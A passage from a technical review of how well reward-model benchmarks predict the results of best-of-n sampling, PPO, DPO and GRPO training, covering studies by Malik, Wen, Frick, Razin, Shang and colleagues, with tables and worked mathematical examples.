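A developer with a few hundred prompts and a trusted way to grade answers can measure the effect of $n$ directly. The first step is to draw, say, $N = 64$ responses to each prompt, then score and grade them all. There is no need to sample again for each smaller $n$. If the reward model ranks a response $i$-th from the bottom, the chance that it would win a random draw of $n$ from the 64 is

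$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting the grades by these chances gives the expected quality at every $n$ from 1 to 64. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used this estimator for their curves. Plotting the results for several checkpoints shows which one selects the best responses at the largest $n$ the developer can run, and whether their quality stops improving at a smaller $n$.

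## Reinforcement learning experiments

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-n sampling, because the policy changes during training. It also takes much more compute, since a researcher has to train and test a new policy for each reward model. Published studies therefore compare at most 17 reward models, so one or two odd results can change the conclusion.

### Seventeen PPO runs

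Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models they had trained to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO in a separate run. They had also sampled the responses for their best-of-16 test from this policy. For PPO, they used prompts from the Tulu preference mix and a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$. They averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tasks from the Allen Institute's evaluation suite for Tulu 3. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1.

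| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on the Tulu mix or both mixes | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on the Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Deliberately bad controls, built on Tulu | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

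The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the top row span almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy overall scored 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. Much of the remaining variation in policy scores is probably noise, since two of the nine reward models have identical listed settings and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3.

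The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, is built on Llama Instruct. The policy trained with it scored 54.5, barely better than without training.

These figures make the results look somewhat better than they were, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint saved during training. If a policy improves slightly and then gets worse, the table shows only the improvement. The policy at 54.5 could have ended the run well below its starting point. For the model trained on reversed labels, even the best checkpoint was 16 points below the start.

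Scores near 60 may also be close to the best this policy can reach with this preference data, since training it on the data with DPO instead gives 60.3. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues found a similar plateau in 2024, when reward models with different accuracies produced similar policies under PPO.

### One set of runs, opposite correlations

The published scores are enough to calculate how well RewardBench 2 predicts the PPO results, but the answer depends almost entirely on which reward models are included.

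| Reward models included | Number | Correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 |
| All except the one trained on reversed labels | 16 | +0.21 |
| All except the three bad controls | 14 | −0.72 |
| Built on Tulu with matching prompts, including the controls | 12 | +0.88 |
| Built on Tulu with matching prompts, without the controls | 9 | −0.26 |

As with best-of-n, the bad controls account for much of the positive correlation (+0.72). The model trained on reversed labels contributes 86 percent of the covariance by itself. Among the 14 usable models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies.

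The three reward models built on Llama Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and three of the lowest PPO scores in this group, so the correlation of −0.72 mostly reflects a difference between base models and doesn't mean that accuracy harms training. Among the nine comparable models, the correlation shrinks to −0.26. With so few models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.5, so the direction of any relationship is unknown.

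Other benchmarks don't predict PPO scores any better for the same 14 models. The correlation is −0.81 for RewardBench, −0.72 for both RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, and −0.29 for PPE Preference. Even the best-of-16 results have a correlation of −0.54 with the PPO results, although both experiments started from the same Tulu policy. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the best best-of-16 results but some of the worst PPO results. So a good best-of-n result, even on the developer's own policy, can't replace testing the reward model in reinforcement learning.

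### The effect of lineage

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of mismatch: building the reward model on a different model from the policy, and training it on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some runs differ in only one of these respects, so the effects of the two mismatches can be separated fairly well.

Policies scored 3 to 6 points lower when the reward model was built on Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Trained on both preference mixes for one epoch at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the reward model built on Tulu scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it reached 60.4. Two reward models built on Llama Instruct with the same data and settings scored 72.6 and 72.1, but their policies reached 54.5 and 55.8. With only the Tulu mix, policies reached 59.5 and 60.3 with the two reward models built on Tulu and 56.4 with the one built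 on Llama Instruct.

Changing the reward model's training data lowered the score less. With the same settings and Tulu as the base, a reward model trained only on the Skywork mix produced a policy that scored 58.5, between 1 and 2 points below the policies from the two reward models trained on the Tulu mix.

The mismatched base models are closely related, despite their different "lineage". Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in the further training that the Allen Institute and Meta gave them. A reward model from an unrelated family might lower the score by more than the 6 points seen here, but the study did not test one. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenizers because they are complicated to use in PPO.

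It is unclear why the base model matters so much. One possible reason is that reward models slightly favour the style of their own base model. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and found that reward models ranked their own base model's responses higher than other reward models did. During PPO, this preference could make Tulu write more like Llama without improving its answers, but nobody has tested whether it does.

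The scale of the scores may also contribute to the gap. If the models built on Llama Instruct produce more widely spread scores, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy less. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with $\beta = 0.0325$ and the gap remained, but that setting weakens the penalty further. A larger $\beta$ would have tested this explanation better.

Malik and colleagues believe they were the first to identify this factor. *It Takes Two* (2024) had already distinguished a reward model's mismatch with its policy from its mismatch with human preferences, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that the most effective reward model changed with the initial policy. More than one group therefore supports the idea that a reward model can suit one policy and not another. The evidence for a penalty when the base models differ comes from three reward models, one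 policy and one training setup.

### Accuracy when the base model is the same

Wen and colleagues' controlled experiment avoids this problem because the policy and all ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. As in their best-of-n test, they used each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as substitutes, but they trained policies with PPO. For each pairing, they measured policy regret, which is how much less true quality improved from training on the substitute than from training directly on the standard.

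| Measure of how well accuracy predicts the result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate substitute | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row is closest to a developer's situation. A developer who picks the substitute with the highest accuracy gets 1 point if its policy turns out to be the best of the nine, 1/2 if it is second best, 1/3 if it is third best, and so on. Picking at random would score 0.31 on average. Picking by accuracy scored 0.52 for PPO, so accuracy is a useful guide but often misses the best choice.

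The positive correlation of 0.64 is consistent with the flat results for the nine Tulu models. Wen and colleagues varied only the label noise, which has a clear effect on accuracy. Differences in learning rate or number of epochs are subtler and may not affect PPO much.

Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, which let the policy drift much further than most developers would allow. That probably makes the results harder to predict than in normal use. Like Gao and colleagues in their overoptimisation experiments, they measured quality with another reward model, so the results would not show any weakness that all ten models shared.

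Wen and colleagues found that mathematics accuracy, the best predictor of mathematics results for best-of-n, was the worst of the five categories at predicting them for PPO, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. They suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO, since every update changes the same policy. Matching the benchmark category to the intended task is therefore less reliable for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, although the code and safety categories still best predicted their own results.

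The other finding is that best-of-n results were easiest to predict from test pairs that set a middling response against a poor one, while PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs that set a very good response against a middling one. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy toward responses near the top of the range, where the reward model has to distinguish good responses from better ones. Many items in older benchmarks include an obviously flawed response, so they test a distinction that stops mattering early in training.

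Reward models of different sizes can also have similar accuracy but produce policies of very different quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that scores a response by comparing it with a reference. The 1.8B and 7B versions did about equally well on preference tests, but PPO training with the 7B version produced clearly better policies.

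### A test with human votes

Most of these experiments evaluate the trained policies with automatic tests or another reward model. For the PPE project, Frick and colleagues had people judge them. They used nine popular reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena without revealing the policies' names. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

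The policies were trained with DPO rather than PPO. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model, so the policies' training data differed only in how the reward models had ranked the responses.

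| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct)* | *1178* |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 38-point gain from the best reward model means users would prefer its policy to the original about 55 percent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including by far the largest, therefore made no measurable difference.

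Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies with lower Arena scores. OffsetBias scores 89.0 on RewardBench and raised the policy's Arena score by 22 points, while Skywork's 27B model scores 93.8 and lowered it slightly. Frick and colleagues had picked strong models from RewardBench, so the range of scores was narrow and chance strongly affected their order. The result is good evidence that RewardBench could no longer rank the leading models in late 2024, but not that a lower score makes a reward model better.

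PPE Preference did much better. Accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results, which rose to 0.80 when a low-end category score replaced the average. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, so the weakest category may matter more than the average.

With nine reward models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metrics and categories, so the highest correlation will be partly due to luck. The benchmark also has an advantage because both its labels and the outcome it predicts are votes from Chatbot Arena. Some of its creators also built the two Athene models that came first, though the voters didn't know which model was which.

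The results give little support to the idea that lineage matters. Skywork's 8B reward model is built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model used as the policy in this experiment, but it produced no gain. InternLM2 7B comes from an unrelated family and produced a gain of 26 points. DPO may be less sensitive to lineage because the reward model only ranks responses from the original policy. Training never searches for new responses that the reward model overrates. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO.

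Two later projects report that a specialised benchmark can predict reinforcement learning results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, while scores on the project's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 percent. The reward models had various base models, but these differences apparently didn't prevent the cultural benchmark from predicting the results.

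*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, likewise reports a closer match with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. In both cases, the team that built the benchmark also chose the downstream test, and the benchmark and the test probably share assumptions about what a good answer is. That limits how useful the results are to anyone else, but it also suggests that developers should write test items that resemble their intended use.

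### Skywork's policies

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used four of Skywork's reward models to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The scores are averages over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Its base model | RewardBench 2 score | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after supervised fine-tuning | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 8B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
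| Skywork 27B v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2 4B | Qwen3 | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | Llama 3.1 | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official instruction-tuned version | | | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Here the benchmark ranks the reward models in exactly the same order as the reinforcement learning results for both policies. Policies trained with the main V2 model did slightly better than Meta's and Alibaba's own tuned versions.

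The best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on Llama, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the lineage finding. None of the four reward models was built on Qwen2.5, so the experiment can't show how much the mismatch hurt performance. The closest, the 4B model from Qwen3, is half the size of the best model and scored almost 9 points lower on RewardBench 2. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the same data might have done better than 52.3.

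The table allows a rough check of whether it helps for the reward model and policy to share a family. The Llama-based V2 model led the Qwen3-based one by 2.7 points when training the Llama policy and by 2.1 points when training the Qwen policy, so sharing a family appears to add about half a point. The difference was similarly small for the older pair, in which the Llama-based 8B model trailed the Gemma-based 27B model by 2.8 points with the Llama policy and by 3.1 with the Qwen policy.

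The Llama policy is an even closer parallel to the Tulu experiment. Skywork apparently fine-tuned it from the Llama base model and then trained it with reward models built on Meta's Instruct version, the same kind of mismatch that ruined the Allen Institute's runs. Training with one of these reward models left the policy 1.6 points below its fine-tuned score, but training with the other raised it 7.7 points above that score, so a mismatch in post-training doesn't always prevent a good result.

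Several differences between the studies could explain this. Skywork took its prompts from the pool of preference data used for the V2 models, so the prompts were similar to those models' training data, and probably less similar to that of the two older models. The V2 models were also trained on far more pairs than the reward models in the Tulu study, so they may be accurate over a wider range of responses.

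Skywork's four benchmarks use language models to judge chat responses, while most of the Tulu tasks have answers that a program can check. A policy can learn to write responses that these judges score highly without getting better at mathematics. If a mismatched reward model mainly makes answers less accurate, Skywork's benchmarks could easily fail to show it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also give only one result for each combination, with no estimate of the noise.

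### Two judges with the same accuracy

A reward model can also be right for the wrong reason, and reinforcement learning may expose this when a benchmark doesn't. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with generative reward models, whose written reasoning can be checked. It compared RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general model.

| Test | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B unsound reasons | Qwen3-14B unsound reasons |
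|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each judge then provided the reward for PPO training of Qwen3-8B. The policy received a reward of 1 when the judge preferred its response to a reference response from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on eight outside tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B, performance collapsed.

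The last two columns may explain this. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation, and counted how often a judge reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because it has bullet points. A benchmark counts that verdict as correct, but rewarding replies on that basis during PPO teaches the policy to add bullet points.

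Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which also requires sound reasoning, reached 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap seems to come from the one collapse. For the six other judges, whose results appear in full, the correlations work out to 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better on all three benchmarks, but accuracy is much more useful than the original figures imply.

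Model family may also have mattered, because the successful judge belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the policy. Lai and colleagues removed that difference in a further comparison by training Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways, rewarding it either for correct verdicts alone or for correct verdicts with sound reasons. Rewarding verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5, but it also raised the share of unsound reasons from 40 to 47 percent, and the trained policy's score rose only from 59.1 to 59.4. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised the policy's score to 61.7.

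A Bradley-Terry reward model produces no reasoning to check, so this method can't be applied to it directly. But its training labels also lack reasons, so it can reward bullet points in the same way.

### Recipe or checkpoint

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's recipe instead of downloading its checkpoint, and to apply it to a model from the same lineage as their policy. In their runs, applying the recipe behind the top-scoring Llama-based reward model to Tulu instead lowered the benchmark score by almost 5 points but raised the policy's score after PPO by almost 6.

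The test is stronger evidence for changing the base model than for choosing a particular recipe. Once the reward model was built on Tulu, the plain Tulu mix worked about as well as the combined mix, although its benchmark score was about 9 points lower. Using the Skywork mix alone, which copies that recipe exactly, gave a higher benchmark score than the Tulu mix but a worse policy, presumably because the Skywork prompts were less like those in the PPO run. A developer who borrows a recipe should therefore add preference pairs for the prompts that the policy will train on.

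Outside developers also can't follow the advice for Skywork's V2 series, because the checkpoint is available but the training pairs needed to reproduce the recipe are not. Skywork's own results suggest that the checkpoint can work well on policies from more than one family, at least for chat. There is even less reason to train a new reward model for DPO, where it only has to rank responses from the starting policy.

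Developers using PPO must often choose between a modest reward model built on their own policy and a much better one built on another model. No published experiment compares these two options at the scale of Skywork's data. A developer could find out which works better for a particular policy by doing a short PPO run with each, tuning the KL penalty separately for each reward model and grading the saved checkpoints with something other than the reward. Separate grading matters because in the RRM-32B run, the reward was still rising while the policy severely deteriorated.

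## Mathematical analyses of why accuracy is not enough

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton, proves this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. These methods make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely if it is below. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, none of them is far from the average and the policy barely changes.

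Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a response that the policy almost never generates hardly affects the variance.

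### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three equally likely responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Middling | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Worst | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Model A has the order right. Model B gets one pair in three wrong, since it prefers the worst response to the middling one.

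The simplest policy to analyse is a tabular softmax policy. Each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Policy gradient training changes the logit of response $i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the response's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. With $g_i$ for the true reward and $\bar g$ for its average, the policy's average true reward then rises at the rate

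$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(g_i - \bar g)(r_i - \bar r)$$

Under model A, the best response scores 0.01 above average and the worst 0.01 below, so the rate is $(0.01 + 0.01)/9 = 0.0022$. Under model B, the average score is −0.167. The best response scores 1.167 above it and the worst 0.333 below, so the rate is $(1.167 + 0.333)/9 = 0.167$. The less accurate model improves the policy 75 times as fast at the first step. Its error does little harm because training makes both of the weaker responses rarer anyway.

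For best-of-n sampling, however, model A does better than model B. With two samples, model A's picks have an average true reward of 0.44, compared with 0.22 for model B's. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

### The theorems

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $\bar v^{-1/3}$, where $\bar v$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this bound tenfold. The bound applies to both the learned reward and the true reward, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy.

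Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when the variance is low. This alone doesn't prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives vanish too, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

The theorem applies to any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax, as language models do. It assumes bounded scores, exact gradients and very small steps. The bound also depends on response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Tabular policies have a tighter bound, which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. In the worked example, raising the average true reward by 0.5 takes at least 54 units of time under model A and at least 0.5 under model B.

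**A more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly.** For any initial tabular policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly, because all its scores fall within a tiny range. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves the policy quickly, because it correctly scores one very good response far above the rest. The general theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. It shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy improves, but it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

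**The best reward model depends on the policy.** Suppose two responses are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that already writes the first response fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model. It learns slowly from the second because nearly everything it writes gets the same low score. The theorem is therefore consistent with results like the poor PPO runs with reward models built on Llama Instruct, but it doesn't show that low variance caused them.

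Both of these results say that such reward models exist. Whether the Bradley-Terry loss tends to produce them is a matter for experiment.

### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts for which the policy had written the responses. To make a sixth, they divided ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

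| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

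They then trained the policy with each model, using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the shrunken ArmoRM than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, it rose more slowly even with ArmoRM itself than with one of its imitations. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imitations and could fall. The accurate models also reached a given true reward with less drift from the original policy.

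Across the first six models in the table, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative only because of the artificial model. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation above 0.99 with each other, so those five can't show which of the two matters.

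Variance also predicted the true gain less well when the team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy.

| Setting | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, another model as the true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' prompts | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

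The accuracy in the last column covers both kinds of response. Variance was a better predictor of how fast the learned score itself rose, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This fits the theory, since variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether the movement helps.

Another experiment used four public reward models and six policies. The table shows the gain in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM.

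| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B | GRM-Gemma 2B | Tulu 2 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
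| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, although the one with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies. High variance does not make up for a lack of accuracy. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy, and its score rose fastest, but it never produced the largest true gain. With the fine-tuned 3B Llama, RM-Gemma's own score rose about twice as much as GRM-Llama's, but the true reward rose less than with GRM-Llama.

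### Whether rescaling solves the problem

One objection is that model A's scores can be rescaled, since they are just the true rewards divided by 100 and shifted, and the shift does not affect the gradient. The GRPO algorithm rescales automatically. It subtracts the group average from each response's score to get the advantage, then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. After this division, the first-step rates in the worked example become 0.27 for model A and 0.20 for model B, so the accurate model has the higher rate.

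The objection also weakens the main experiment. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation would undo the shrinking that produced the artificial model, and RLOO doesn't do this. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by a single standard deviation, computed over all prompts. A model whose scores differ a lot from one prompt to another then appears to have low variance within prompts, even if those differences are only arbitrary offsets.

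In a check with the 1B policy, they instead divided each model's rewards by their typical spread within a prompt, which gives every model the same average variance. The original variance then correlated at 0.28 with the true gain, compared with 0.42 for accuracy on the policy's responses. Neither correlation is reliable with only six models, but variance did not appear to be the better predictor once the scales matched.

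But rescaling can't remove noise. Suppose each of model A's scores includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 60 percent of the variation between its scores is then error, and the division enlarges that error along with the real differences. In model B's scores, the same error would account for about 0.01 percent of the variation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument about GRPO and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its test with a Bradley-Terry style reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and diversity of responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result that, with the division, the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance, all else equal.

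*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. It analyzes rewards that mark an answer right or wrong, where noise is less of a concern, so it doesn't conflict with the warning about noise in learned scores.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead spreads out the scores of a group of responses as far as possible while keeping their average and order. With limits of −1 and 1, this would turn model A's scores into 1, 0.03 and −1. It would spread three scores just as far if their tiny differences were entirely due to error.

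Rescaling also doesn't help when the score differences are in responses that the policy hardly ever writes. If the only response with a distinctive score has a probability of one in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight samples will contain it. In all the other groups the scores are equal, so rescaling has no effect. In GRPO runs with the public reward models, the 1B Pythia policy still gained 0.131 from GRM-Gemma but only 0.067 from GRM-Llama, while the 1B Llama Instruct policy did about equally well with both.

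The objection therefore leaves a narrower claim than the theorem's. Compressed scores are easy to fix by rescaling, but a policy will still train slowly if the reward model can't reliably tell apart the responses the policy actually writes.

### Errors that help and errors that don't matter

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group, examines which scoring errors do damage. It starts from the logit formula in the worked example, $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. A response's logit rises only if the response scores above the policy's current average, and it rises slowly if the policy rarely writes that response. The effect of a wrong score depends on both conditions.

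| Error in the score | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong, but still below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the response is really the best one |
| Wrong, for a response the policy almost never writes | Harmless |
| Too low, for a common but mediocre response | Can help |
| Higher than the best response's score, for a bad response | Harmful, since the policy may learn to write the bad response |
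| Middling, for a common bad response | Harmful, since it delays progress |

The guarantee about rare responses weakens quickly as training continues. For a tabular policy, Shang and colleagues prove that errors of size 1 change the trained policy by at most 1 percent over one unit of training time if the affected responses start with a combined probability below about one in a million. Each further unit of time divides that limit by about 22,000. In the worked example, a policy trained on the true reward gains about 0.22 per unit at the start, so the guarantee covers only early training and does not rule out overoptimisation later.

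One simulation has five possible responses. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 percent. A mediocre one has a true reward of 0.8 and starts at 50 percent. The other three each have a true reward of −1 and share the remaining 45 percent.

If the reward model gives the true rewards, the average score is 0. The best response's logit rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre one's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, eight times as fast. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the best response becomes rarer even though it has the highest score. The policy ends up writing the mediocre response almost every time, and training stalls because almost all its responses get the same score.

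If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average score falls to −0.9 and only the best response is above it, so the policy moves straight towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time between the two cases grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks.

The error helps only a developer who wants the best response and trains for long enough. At the first step, the average true reward rises at a rate of about 0.23 with correct scores and falls slightly with incorrect scores. The theorem is about the time needed to exceed the mediocre response's reward, so it leaves out the period when correct scores do better.

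Reward variance at the start of training would not reveal that the policy will get stuck on the mediocre response. The variance is initially 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the wrong ones, and it collapses only when the policy settles on that response.

The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. The main theorem also assumes that the responses are unrelated. If the best and mediocre responses have similar features, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and a low score for the mediocre response could then do harm. A real language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so learning one response may or may not help it learn another.

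Shang and colleagues found a similar trap in a real model, using rewards that a program can check. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to start with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each rule earned half credit, the model learned only the easier one. When it earned credit only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

### Harm-aware accuracy

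The theory suggests a change to how benchmarks count mistakes. Ordinary accuracy gives credit only when the right response $y^+$ outscores every wrong response $y_k^-$. Harm-aware accuracy also gives credit when every wrong response scores below $\bar V(x)$, the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt:

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y_1^-,\ldots,\,y_K^-) \in S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

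Here $S$ is the set of test items, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right response scores 1.2, the wrong one 1.5, and the policy's responses average 2.0. The order is wrong, but training would discourage both responses because they score below the average, so the item counts as correct. If the wrong response had scored 2.4, the item would count as an error. The measure requires sampling the policy's responses to each prompt, and Shang and colleagues sampled ten.

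They tested it by training four policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The table gives rank correlations, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the gain in true reward.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
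| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The first two measures use the training prompts. Harm-aware accuracy predicted the results better for both Llama policies but made almost no difference for the other two policies. For Qwen, the two measures rank the 13 reward models identically. An untuned model's responses get low scores, so few wrong responses fall below the average and the new rule rarely applies.

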